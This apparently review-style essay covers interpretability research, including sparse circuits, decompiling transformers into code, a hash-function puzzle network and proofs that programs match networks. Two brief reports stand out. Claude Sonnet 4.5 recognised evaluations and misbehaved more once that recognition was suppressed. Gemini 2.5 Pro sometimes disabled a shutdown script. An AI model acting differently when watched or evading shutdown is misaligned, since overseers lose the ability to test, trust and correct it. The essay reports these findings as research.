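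They measured readability on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning procedure looked for the smallest circuit whose loss stayed at or below 0.15. In nats, the usual unit, that corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86 per cent. The procedure removed parts of the network by fixing each one at its average value over the training data. Circuit size was the number of nonzero weights connecting the remaining parts. On average, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar language-modelling performance. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so by these tests the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

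The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. Near the end of the string, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the output. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a given model size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models.

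A circuit can be readable on one task even if its weights also do other things on other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore examined single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had a meaning of their own, a far larger fraction than in dense models. Other researchers go further and train models that can be converted directly into code.

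### Locating a fault and repairing it

Debugging in Somani's sense starts with tracing a failure to a mechanism, and attribution graphs have begun to help with this. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies them to systems that look up documents before answering. However, it merges the features at each token, so the graphs show which words influenced the answer but not which mechanism did.

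The weight-sparse models provide a clearer case. Gao and colleagues studied how one of them decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. This algorithm is flawed because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Take a simplified version in which each open bracket counts as 1, every other token as 0, and the threshold is 0.15:

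| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | one bracket | yes |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | two brackets | yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | one bracket | no |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | two brackets | no |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit and then produced them in the model. The first kind also occurred in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that they had located the fault, because they predicted errors that they had not used to build their explanation.

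They used the diagnosis to predict failures but did not repair the model. In the simplified version, changing the threshold would not be enough, because the short flat list and the long nested list have the same average. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 would fix the long list and break the short one. Multiplying the average by the number of tokens would restore a true count, but the stray bracket in the comment would still cause an error. An engineer would have to change the algorithm in two places and then check what else uses the same signal.

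Editing an ordinary, dense model through its sparse counterpart is at an earlier stage. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They took a prompt with a double-quoted string, changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model to "single", and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change to a signal for colons had a weaker effect. These experiments measure the intended effect on chosen prompts, but an engineer repairing a model would also need to check that the edit left other behavior unchanged.

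Side effects are hard to rule out even when an edit is useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 essay by Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind, discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had found no misbehaviour, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The simplest reading is that the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests. But the direction might also have represented something related to misbehaviour, so the edit itself could have caused the rise. Nanda and his team doubt this but think it needs checking.

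Testing can only partly rule out unwanted changes from an edit. If an engineer runs 1,000 randomly chosen prompts through the edited model and finds none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000. Models also compensate for damage, as Somani's GPT-2-sized model did when he disabled the two heads in its quote circuit. Nanda and his team call this self-repair and list it among the reasons experiments on a network's components are hard to interpret.

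Some faults can be diagnosed without inspecting a network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team read its written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. After they specified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This took much less work than tracing a circuit, but it left the model itself unchanged.

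### The dispute over aims

Nanda's team has given up nearly complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now regrets judging progress by reconstruction error, because nobody could say how much a lower but nonzero error mattered. It learned more from tests on practical tasks. The team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, autoencoders did no better than a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

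They therefore recommend choosing a concrete task related to safety, trying the simplest methods first, and judging all research by results on such tasks. They still value autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for. They see ambitious work as one bet among several and think an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere, but they do not claim that it is useless or should stop.

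Leo Gao, who led the weight-sparse work, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in a personal essay of December 2025, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares current practice to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture, whereas a real debugger reveals wrong assumptions the programmer did not know about. He also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see when it will stop working, which matters if future systems differ greatly from today's.

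Gao thinks his programme can measure its progress too. One test is to replace a feature's activations with those predicted by its written explanation and see whether the model still performs well. He says every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests available, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this to mean there is plenty of room to improve, and considers an "interpretable GPT-1" (OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018) a plausible goal. He concedes that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

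On that last point, a commenter under the essay argues that to be certain of an answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could invalidate the answer, and no human can take in that much detail. If Gao would settle for good but incomplete arguments, the commenter adds, his programme is not obviously different from the pragmatic one.

For most present uses, the pragmatic case seems stronger, since partial understanding has already helped with real models and nobody has fully reverse-engineered one. A steering direction can improve a test without anyone knowing what the rest of the network does, but a decompiled program meant to replace the network has to account for the rest. Nanda and his team suspect that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and they are content to ignore the tail or bound it. A proof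 would have to account for the tail, but it could use a bound to do so.

### What translation and proof need from inspection

**Named variables.** A program needs variables with exact definitions, and researchers have found some by inspecting networks. The quote-type neuron in the sparse model is positive for one kind of quotation mark and negative for the other, which is easy to translate into code. Most labels in large models are less exact. A feature labelled "harmful request" may vary in strength for reasons the label doesn't capture, and Gao and colleagues note that some of their own features carry information in their magnitude as well as in whether they are on. Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku uses many overlapping rules of thumb, such as "near 50" and "ends in 5", rather than the single procedure a programmer would expect.

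Small circuits exist for simple tasks in specially trained models, but the evidence in ordinary models is more mixed. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched several language models for the part of the network that best approximates a given output. They found a small part, mostly in the early layers, that could reproduce the model's most likely tokens. However, the part that works for one output may not work for the next, and extracting a program requires a circuit that works across a whole domain.

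**A bound on the remainder.** If y(x) is the true output of an MLP layer and ŷ(x) the readable reconstruction, a proof needs some number ε for which

‖y(x) − ŷ(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the domain D.

A nonzero error is small enough if the property still holds after the later layers have enlarged the error as much as they can. Checking this requires a bound on the largest error, which an average does not provide. An average error of 0.1 could mean 0.05 on 99 inputs out of 100 and 5.05 on the remaining one, and an attacker would look for that input. The errors that Ameisen and colleagues report for their transcoders are averages over sampled text. An error node records the exact difference on a single prompt but does not limit it on other prompts, and the fixed attention weights would need a separate bound. Hadad and colleagues have proved bounds on the outputs of circuits in image classifiers,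 within small neighbourhoods of chosen images.

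## Extracting a program from a trained network

A readable program needs variables and rules for updating them, and a trained network has neither in a form a person could copy out. MIPS, a 2024 system from Michaud and colleagues, was an early attempt to recover both automatically. Later methods apply the same idea to transformers, but still mostly to small ones trained on a single task.

### From a recurrent network to Python

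In the recurrent networks that MIPS converts, a vector called the hidden state, h, carries information from each step to the next:

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i),

where x_i is the input at step i, y_i is the output, and f and g are small feedforward networks.

The system first searches for the smallest network that can learn the task. It trains five copies of each design from different random starting weights and accepts the design only if at least one copy answers all 65,536 examples in a test batch correctly.

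Even the smallest successful network usually has weights that look random, because many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, multiplying the hidden state by any invertible matrix leaves the function unchanged if the weights that read the state undo the multiplication. MIPS uses this freedom to pick simpler weights. Where it can, it stops the hidden values from influencing one another. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

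One of Michaud and colleagues' tasks, Sum_Last2, asks for the sum of the last two numbers in the list so far. Suppose training has produced the following rules, which are invented for illustration:

new h1 = 2x + (h1 + h2)/3, new h2 = x − (h1 + h2)/3, y = (2h1 − h2)/3.

Starting from (0, 0), the inputs 3, 5 and 2 give these values:

| Input | Hidden state | Output | Integers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
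| 3 | (6, 3) | 3 | (3, 0) |
| 5 | (13, 2) | 8 | (5, 3) |
| 2 | (9, −3) | 7 | (2, 5) |

The outputs are right, but the hidden states look meaningless. The next component, the integer autoencoder, checks whether they lie on a regular grid. Michaud and colleagues explain this with points on a line, at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the points are 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the integer k can replace the original number. In the example here, every hidden state has the form

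c · (2, 1) + p · (1, −1),

where c and p are the integers in the last column of the table. They turn out to be the current input and the previous one.

Once the states are integers, lookup tables can replace f and g. If there are finitely many states and inputs, the result is a finite-state machine: a list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. In the example, state (3, 0) with input 5 leads to (5, 3), and state (5, 3) with input 2 leads to (2, 5).

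The last step, symbolic regression, looks for the simplest formulas that fit the tables. For integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it searches through combinations of ten basic operations. It then inserts the formulas into a template for a Python loop. For Sum_Last2, the result would amount to this:

```
c, p = 0, 0
for x in inputs:
    c, p = x, c
    outputs.append(c + p)
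```

A correct program can still be awkward to read, because the same grid has more than one pair of basis vectors. With (3, 0) and (1, −1) as the basis, the integers would be c and d = p − c, and the output would be 2c + d. This program would give the same answers, but a reader would have to work out what d is for.

For tasks on bits, MIPS handles this problem by brute force. If the hidden states form four clusters, it tries all 24 ways of labelling them with two bits and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. The binary adder that Michaud and colleagues later proved correct came from clusters of this kind. Three bits allow 40,320 labellings and four bits about 21 trillion, so trying every labelling quickly becomes impractical as the number of bits grows.

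MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where a solution meant a program with 100 per cent accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest language models, solved 30 when given examples and asked for code. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, without using any human-written programs as training data. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly, so in the 30 tasks that MIPS missed, it failed to extract a program from a network that had learned the task.

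### Running a compiler backwards

Another approach is to train a second network to do the decompiling. This requires many examples of weights paired with the programs they implement, but hardly any trained networks come with such a program. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, can supply these pairs because it takes a program written in RASP and produces the weights of a transformer that implements it.

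In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a model to recover the programs from the weights. After training on about 550,000 pairs, the model reproduced 26 per cent of the test programs exactly when it wrote them from start to finish. In all, 73 per cent of its programs computed the same function as the original, though many were written differently, for instance with two independent variables defined in the opposite order. Another 18 per cent ran but computed something else, and 9 per cent did not run.

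Longer programs would be harder to decompile, because a single wrong symbol can make the whole program wrong. If a decompiler gets each symbol right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will write a 30-symbol program correctly about 74 per cent of the time, but a 300-symbol program only about 5 per cent.

Tracr networks are much easier to decompile than ordinary ones. Each has a short program by construction, and the decompiler is tested on programs from the same random generator as its training programs. Tracr's weight matrices are mostly zeros with a few clear lines and triangles, and they have no superposition, whereas ordinary training produces matrices that look like noise. Even so, the decompiler had roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the largest networks it could translate. A high success rate on Tracr networks is therefore weak evidence that the method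 would work on networks trained in the ordinary way.

The same caution applies to a result in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), which describes networks that play the video game Breakout using weights written directly by language models instead of learned through training. The two that played well used 4 and 6 per cent of their available weights, while a network trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method used nearly all of them.

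Two AI agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then independently translated Astra's network into Python. They had the weights, the architecture and the game's source code, but could not run the network. Both found that the network ignores the bricks, which would be hard to notice in a list of weights. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, could not write a strong Breakout network itself, but its translation of Astra's network matched the original in every game state.

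The size of the weights affected which board positions the translated rules were exact for. Astra's decision units had weights between 200 and 1,000, which always switched them fully on or off, so the rules were exact even for positions that cannot occur in a game. The units in Opus 5.5's network had weights of only 3 or −3, so rules could replace them exactly only for positions that can occur.

### Transformers designed to become code

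A compromise is to let training find the algorithm but restrict the network so that it is easy to convert into a program. In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this with Transformer Programs, which are transformers with discrete internal values and attention heads that pick out a single position instead of averaging over many. Each head also writes its output to a separate variable that later parts of the program can use, instead of adding it to a shared residual stream.

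Gradient training needs smooth functions, so a designer has to introduce discrete choices gradually. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) do this in their Discrete Transformer with a temperature, which controls how sharply the network chooses between options. Suppose a softmax divides two scores, 2 and 1, by the temperature before turning them into weights. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At 0.1, the first weight is 0.99995, which is almost a definite choice. After training, Zhang and colleagues use hypothesis tests and symbolic regression to recover the program.

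They report results comparable to those of MIPS on the discrete tasks that both methods can handle, and their method also handles tasks with continuous intermediate values. As with the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, the restriction must be applied during training, so the method cannot decompile an existing network.

### An exact translation of an ordinary transformer

The method of Huang and colleagues starts from small transformers trained in the usual way, with a design like GPT-2's. It translates each one into their dialect of RASP, called D-RASP. A program starts with two variables: "token", which records the token at each position, and "pos", which records the position itself. Both are lists of zeros with a single 1. Four operations do the rest:

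| Operation | Part of the transformer | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| select | attention scores | a score for each pair of positions, α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s) |
| aggregate | attention averages | a weighted average of a variable over positions up to i, with weights from the scores |
| element-wise operation | MLP layer | some function f of the variables at each position separately |
| project | final matrix | a score for each possible next token |

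The translation relies on keeping the contents of the residual stream apart. At the start, the stream at position i is E·token(i) + P·pos(i), where E and P are the matrices that convert tokens and positions into vectors. A head multiplies a query from position i with a key from position s, so its score is

(E·token(i) + P·pos(i))ᵀ QᵀK (E·token(s) + P·pos(s)).

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, which become four select operations. For example, the term that links tokens to tokens uses the matrix EᵀQᵀKE, which has a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible earlier one. A person can therefore look up the score that a current "b" gives an earlier "a". The table's size depends on the vocabulary, not on the network's width.

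The head's output is an average, and it splits in the same way because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. One part comes from tokens and the other from positions, and each becomes a new variable. An MLP layer isn't linear, so it doesn't split exactly, and in the exact translation it stays a single function of all the variables before it.

The input-dependent divisor in layer normalisation would break this argument, so Huang and colleagues replace the whole operation with

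(x − x̄) · γ′ + β,

where γ′ is constant. The translation is guaranteed to be exact only if this makes no difference to the model. In practice they fit γ′ to keep the difference small and then test whether the modified model still matches the original.

The program is exact but far too long, because each layer works with every variable from the layers before. In a model with four heads per layer, each head adds an averaged version of every existing variable, so the number of variables grows fivefold. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP layer into separate functions, one for each input, which doubles that number. The total therefore grows tenfold with each layer, and the number of select operations grows a hundredfold, since every head needs one for each pair of variables.

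For a four-layer model, the count goes as follows:

| Part of the model | Variables at the start | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Layer 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| Layer 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| Layer 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |
| Output | 20,000 | 20,002 |

These add up to the 16,201,616 lines that Huang and colleagues report for a four-layer model. A one-layer model with four heads takes 56 lines. Both figures assume that the MLP layers have been split, which is generally an approximation. For instance, ReLU(1 + (−1)) is 0, but ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1. Without splitting, their formula gives 38 lines for the one-layer model and 331,700 for the four-layer model, which is still too long to read.

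### From 16 million lines to three

Most of those lines have little or no effect on the answer. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues attach a gate to each connection in the model. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the signal that would have passed through, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. They then train the gates and constants to reduce

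difference from the original model's predictions + λ × number of open connections.

A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the model less closely. They try many values of λ and keep the shortest program that passes their 90 per cent match test.

They avoid writing out all 16 million lines by first pruning whole connections, such as the one from a particular head to a particular MLP layer, which removes large groups of lines at once. They then separate the surviving connections into individual paths, and finally into individual query–key pairs, pruning again each time.

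After this, the program may be short but still contain matrices of arbitrary numbers. In the last stage, Huang and colleagues try to replace these matrices with simple operations, called primitives, from a prepared library. One primitive for select matches equal tokens, and another picks out the position just before the current one. A primitive for MLP layers keeps only the largest entry of a vector. They accept a replacement if the program still matches the model well enough. When no primitive fits, they push the entries of a matrix towards zero and whole numbers, or examine an MLP layer by comparing sample inputs with their effects.

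Both the 56-line and the 16-million-line programs came from models trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, and both shrank to the same three lines. Slightly simplified, they are:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Take the string "babc". The model receives a start marker, the four letters and a separator, and has to answer at the separator. Line 1 has no select operation, as the empty brackets show, so every position gets equal weight. The average of the six token vectors is then a histogram:

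a: 1/6, b: 2/6, c: 1/6, start marker: 1/6, separator: 1/6.

Line 2 passes each letter's share to the score for the same letter. The two markers contribute nothing, though the listing leaves this detail out. Line 3 turns the scores into probabilities, and b gets the highest probability because it has the largest share. The program works for strings of any length because a letter with the highest count also has the highest share.

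Ten one-layer models trained on this task from different random starting weights all yielded the same program, even though pruning had left seven different sets of connections. The program does not record which head did the averaging, so models that do the same computation in different heads can share one program, while their ordinary circuit diagrams would look different.

Another model learned to copy a list of numbers with no repeats. For each position, its program stores the token before it. To choose the next output, the program finds the position whose stored token equals the current token and copies the token at that position. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23, the program finds the position of 6, where the stored token is 23, and outputs 6. This would fail if 23 appeared twice in the list, because two positions would match. Researchers had previously found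 this mechanism, called an induction head, by inspecting networks, but here the method produced it automatically.

A third program tracks brackets, nested up to four deep. It starts from the same kind of histogram, with shares for opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. An opening bracket is allowed when

share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start marker.

The text always has one start marker, so the marker's share is 1 divided by the length of the text. Multiplying both sides of the rule by the length converts it from shares to counts, so that fewer than four brackets may be open. This avoids a flaw in the bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found in their weight-sparse model, where the average number of open brackets fell as the text got longer.

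Only some matrices had such a simple replacement. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 per cent of the select operations, 30 per cent of the projections and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. Average agreement with the models stayed at 95 per cent, but some programs lost accuracy as they became more readable. Agreement fell from 92 to 80 per cent for a model that had to find the majority in three interleaved strings, and from 94 to 86 per cent for one that counted from one number to another. Both final figures are below the 90 per cent that Huang and colleagues require after pruning.

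### Which transformers could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to decompile only the models that still worked on the longer inputs. A short program usually works on inputs of any length, so a model that has learned such a program should generalise, while a model that relies on many special cases probably would not.

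| | Tasks | Tasks with a model that generalised | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules) | 17 | 14 | 9 |

For each task, these figures use the model that generalised best out of many designs and training settings, so the success rate would probably be lower for randomly chosen models.

The three algorithmic tasks that failed were copying strings with repeats, deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, and adding binary numbers. The transformer trained on addition was right on only 50 per cent of short inputs and almost none of the longer ones. It therefore had no working adder to extract, whereas MIPS could extract one from a recurrent network because that network had learned to add.

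Huang and colleagues could decompile a two-layer model with one head per layer that had learned to copy lists without repeats and was still 99 per cent accurate on the longest inputs. They could not decompile a four-layer model with four heads per layer trained on the same task, which was equally good on short lists but failed on all of the longest ones. The larger model had more than enough capacity for the smaller model's short program but had apparently learned something else.

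Another possible explanation is that the extracted program has to match the model on long inputs too, including those where the model makes mistakes, and the mistakes may be harder to describe than the correct behaviour. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and required a match only on the short inputs. Three could then be decompiled. For the other three, the match was still close to zero after layer normalisation had been replaced, even though the models' answers were almost all correct. Evidently, the method can fail to find a program even in a network that gets the right answers.

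Models that generalise cannot always be decompiled either. Five models for formal languages generalised perfectly, but decompiling them failed because they relied on layer normalisation that no constant could replace. One of them had learned brackets nested up to three deep. The models for depths of two, four and twelve could all be decompiled, so the obstacle was what that particular model had learned rather than the difficulty of the language.

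Retraining with different random starting weights produced a few more exceptions. On the interleaved majority task, two of ten models could be decompiled although none of them generalised by Huang and colleagues' standard. On a harder copying task, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. The connection between generalisation and short programs is therefore strong in these experiments but not exact.

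### A hash function hidden in a network

The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle that illustrates decompilation by hand. It released a network that takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost every input, and asked readers to work out what the network does. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a solver's write-up, the network has 2,721 linear layers and 55 inputs.

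Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* follows one successful solver, a student named Alex. He noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, which meant that someone had designed the network instead of training it. The last two layers were easy to understand. They compare a 16-byte value from the earlier layers with a fixed 16-byte value, using this expression for each byte:

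ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

For whole numbers this is 1 if v equals x, and 0 otherwise. The network adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is positive only if every byte matches.

Alex then tried to find a matching input without understanding the other layers. He turned the network into an integer programming problem, in which each ReLU needs an extra variable to record whether it is on. The solver did not finish, even after he reduced the network from about two million nodes to 75,000 by merging units that only passed values along. Next he used bound propagation to show that many units could take only a few values, and gave the problem to a solver for Boolean formulas. After a day, the number of variables had fallen from 200,000 to 20,000, and then progress stopped.

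He got further by thinking about who might have built the network. A puzzle designer would want a function that is hard to reverse. The layer widths also repeated in 32 identical blocks, so he asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks. A hash function turns a text into a fixed-length value from which the text is very hard to recover. He then ran several hash functions on sample texts and compared the results with the values inside the network, and only MD5 matched.

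This match was tested but not proved, and Alex found that the network's results were wrong for texts longer than 32 characters. MD5 records the length of the text in bits, using several bytes that can each hold a number up to 255. A length of 384 bits should be stored as 128 and 1, meaning 128 + 1 × 256, but the network put 384 in the first byte. Alex spent two days matching the network's neurons to MD5's variables and worked out how to modify the algorithm to reproduce the fault, which Jane Street's designers had not known about.

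By then Alex understood the network better than its designers, but he still did not have the answer. To get a positive output, he needed a text with a particular MD5 value, and there are 2^128 possible values. MD5's source code is public and easy to read, but nobody has a practical way to run it backwards. The designers had chosen a text that was easy to guess, two lowercase English words separated by a space, and had left hints to that effect. Alex had already tried about 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words without success, but a longer list gave him the answer.

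Knowing the program made some questions about the network easy and left others hard. For instance, the output can never exceed 1, because the last layer adds at most sixteen 1s and subtracts 15. This follows from the last two layers, without knowing about MD5. The claim that the output is 0 for every text is false, but finding the counterexample means finding a text with a given hash. Recognising MD5 let Alex test each guess much faster, without running thousands of layers, but it did not reduce the number of possible texts.

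### Whether language models contain short programs

*Decompiling Transformers*, a summary for general readers by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues of their own work, limits its positive answer to small models and simple tasks. The researchers doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but have more hope for the parts that handle individual algorithmic tasks. Induction heads, which have been found in real language models, do essentially what the extracted copying program does. This suggests that similar small programs may exist inside much larger models, but nobody has yet tested the method on a model that large.

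Layer normalisation is a technical obstacle that looks manageable. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 so that constants could replace the normalisation divisors with little loss of performance. But a program extracted afterwards would describe the fine-tuned model, and linking it to the original would take further work. Most current language models also encode positions differently from GPT-2, so the method would have to be adapted.

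Size is a more serious obstacle. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. By Huang and colleagues' formula, its full translation would have more than 10^26 lines, even without splitting the MLP layers. They could avoid writing out most of these lines by pruning in stages, as they did with the small models. But this works only if the first stage removes most of the connections, and many more connections may matter in a model that does thousands of different things.

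The tables that make small programs readable become very large as the vocabulary grows. For a task on 26 letters, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens has fewer than a thousand entries, not counting the markers. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the same table would have about 2.5 billion entries, roughly twenty times the number of weights in GPT-2 small. One of the extracted copying programs uses a variable with an entry for every combination of three tokens, which would require more than 10^14 entries for GPT-2. Nobody could read such a table unless it followed a simple pattern, even if it counted as a single line of code.

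A sensible test would therefore be to choose one narrow task that a language model does reliably, such as copying a name from earlier in the text, and try to extract a program that works for prompts of any length and wording. If this worked, it would show that at least some of the model's behaviour comes from a short program. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might use a short program that the method cannot isolate, or it might combine many rules of thumb, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds numbers. The second possibility would be a bigger obstacle to replacing the network with code, since the extracted program might be nearly as complicated as the part of the network it came from.

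## Checking that the extracted program matches the network

A proof about an extracted program covers only the program. For example, the three-line program that Huang and colleagues extracted for finding the most frequent letter in a string is easy to prove correct. But the proof doesn't involve the transformer's weights, so it would remain valid even if the transformer failed on some string. To draw conclusions about the transformer, someone must also check how closely the program matches it. They can measure how often the two agree on a sample of inputs, or prove a limit on how much their outputs can differ.

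### What agreement on a sample establishes

The 90 per cent match test of Huang and colleagues relies on random samples, and even a perfect score on such a test leaves some room for error. Suppose the program and the network disagree on a fraction p of all inputs. The chance that n independent samples contain no disagreement is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

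(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

With no mismatch in 10,000 samples, the upper limit on the mismatch rate is about 0.03 per cent, so the program and the network could still disagree on about 300 inputs in every million.

The formula assumes that the samples are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate by mistake. In a pilot experiment, Somani's 128 test prompts turned out to be 16 templates repeated eight times each. With a perfect score, the limit is 2.3 per cent for 128 independent prompts but 17 per cent for 16. He did not use these results as evidence of generalisation.

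Choosing a program by its score also makes that score weaker evidence that the program matches the network. Suppose ten programs each match the network on 89 per cent of inputs, and a researcher tests each one on 1,000 inputs and accepts any that scores at least 90 per cent. Each program has about a one-in-six chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is more than 80 per cent. The researcher can correct for this by testing the chosen program again on fresh inputs, as Somani did with the circuits that had looked perfect on the prompts used to select them.

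The limit also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. A program might match its network except on strings whose first eight letters are identical. About one in eight billion random strings over 26 letters has this form, so 10,000 samples would almost certainly include none, but someone looking for a failure could easily write one.

### Carrying a proof across with a margin

A proved limit on the difference removes the dependence on sampling. Let f(x) be the network's output and g(x) the program's, and suppose that

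|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ d for every x in the domain D.

If g(x) is at least c + d throughout D, then f(x) is at least c there, because f(x) can be at most d below g(x). When a property compares two scores, the margin has to be 2d, as in the earlier aircraft example.

The network with two ReLU units from the earlier examples shows how a solver could find d. It computes

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

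Suppose an analyst describes the network with the program "return 2·x1 if x1 is positive, otherwise 0", or g = ReLU(2x1). This is a poor description when both inputs range from −1 to 1. For example, at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the network outputs 1 and the program outputs 0. Their outputs are much closer if x1 stays between 0.4 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5.

On this smaller domain, both outputs range from 0.8 to 2. If a solver knew only these ranges, it could conclude no more than that the difference is at most 1.2. It has to compare the two on the same input, which it can do by treating the difference as a single network:

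h = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(2x1).

The last unit is always on, because 2x1 is at least 0.8. The inputs to the other two units range from −0.1 to 1.5, so the solver encloses each unit between straight lines. The lower line z gives h ≥ 0. The upper line, 0.9375z + 0.09375, gives

h ≤ 0.1875 − 0.125x1,

which is at most 0.1375. Splitting into cases improves this. If both units are on, h is 0. If only the second is on, h equals −x1 − x2, which is at most 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the opposite case gives the same limit. They cannot both be off, because their inputs add up to 2x1, which is positive. So d is 0.1.

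The program never returns less than 0.8 on this domain, which proves that the network never outputs less than 0.7. This bound is 0.1 below the network's true minimum of 0.8 because the proof allowed for errors in both directions. The solver also showed that h is never negative, so the network's output is never below the program's, which gives the exact bound of 0.8.

A solver can handle more complicated programs in the same way if it can turn each "if" into a case and write out each loop for a fixed number of steps. This works for strings of a fixed length. A program that accepts strings of any length needs either a separate check for each length or a proof that covers them all.

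Proving d can also be harder than proving the original property directly. The solver still has to analyze every relevant part of the network, and closeness to a particular program is often a stronger claim than a single limit on the output. Proving d is most useful when there are many properties to prove, because the same d can be reused for all of them.

### Proved agreement between circuits and networks

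Hadad and colleagues have proved limits of this kind for circuits in image networks. In their "siamese encoding," they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and give both the same input. They fix the values of the parts left out of the circuit, then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two sets of outputs stay within the tolerance.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its neurons or convolutional filters (small pattern detectors), from the later layers to the earlier ones. It drops each part if the remaining circuit still passes the check. One version checks agreement only on a batch of three pictures, while the other requires a proof for every input in a small neighbourhood of each picture.

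| Network | Parts | Average size, chosen on samples | Share that held throughout the neighbourhoods | Average size, chosen by proof | Average time by proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
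| TaxiNet (runway pictures) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits chosen by proof match the network throughout the neighbourhoods, since the search rejects any that do not. They are only slightly larger than the circuits chosen by sampling, but finding them took longer than the sampling search, which finished in less than a second. The comparison probably understates how well sampling can work, because a researcher could easily check thousands of altered pictures rather than just the original three. It does show that a circuit can match its network on the pictures used to choose it and fail on nearly identical ones.

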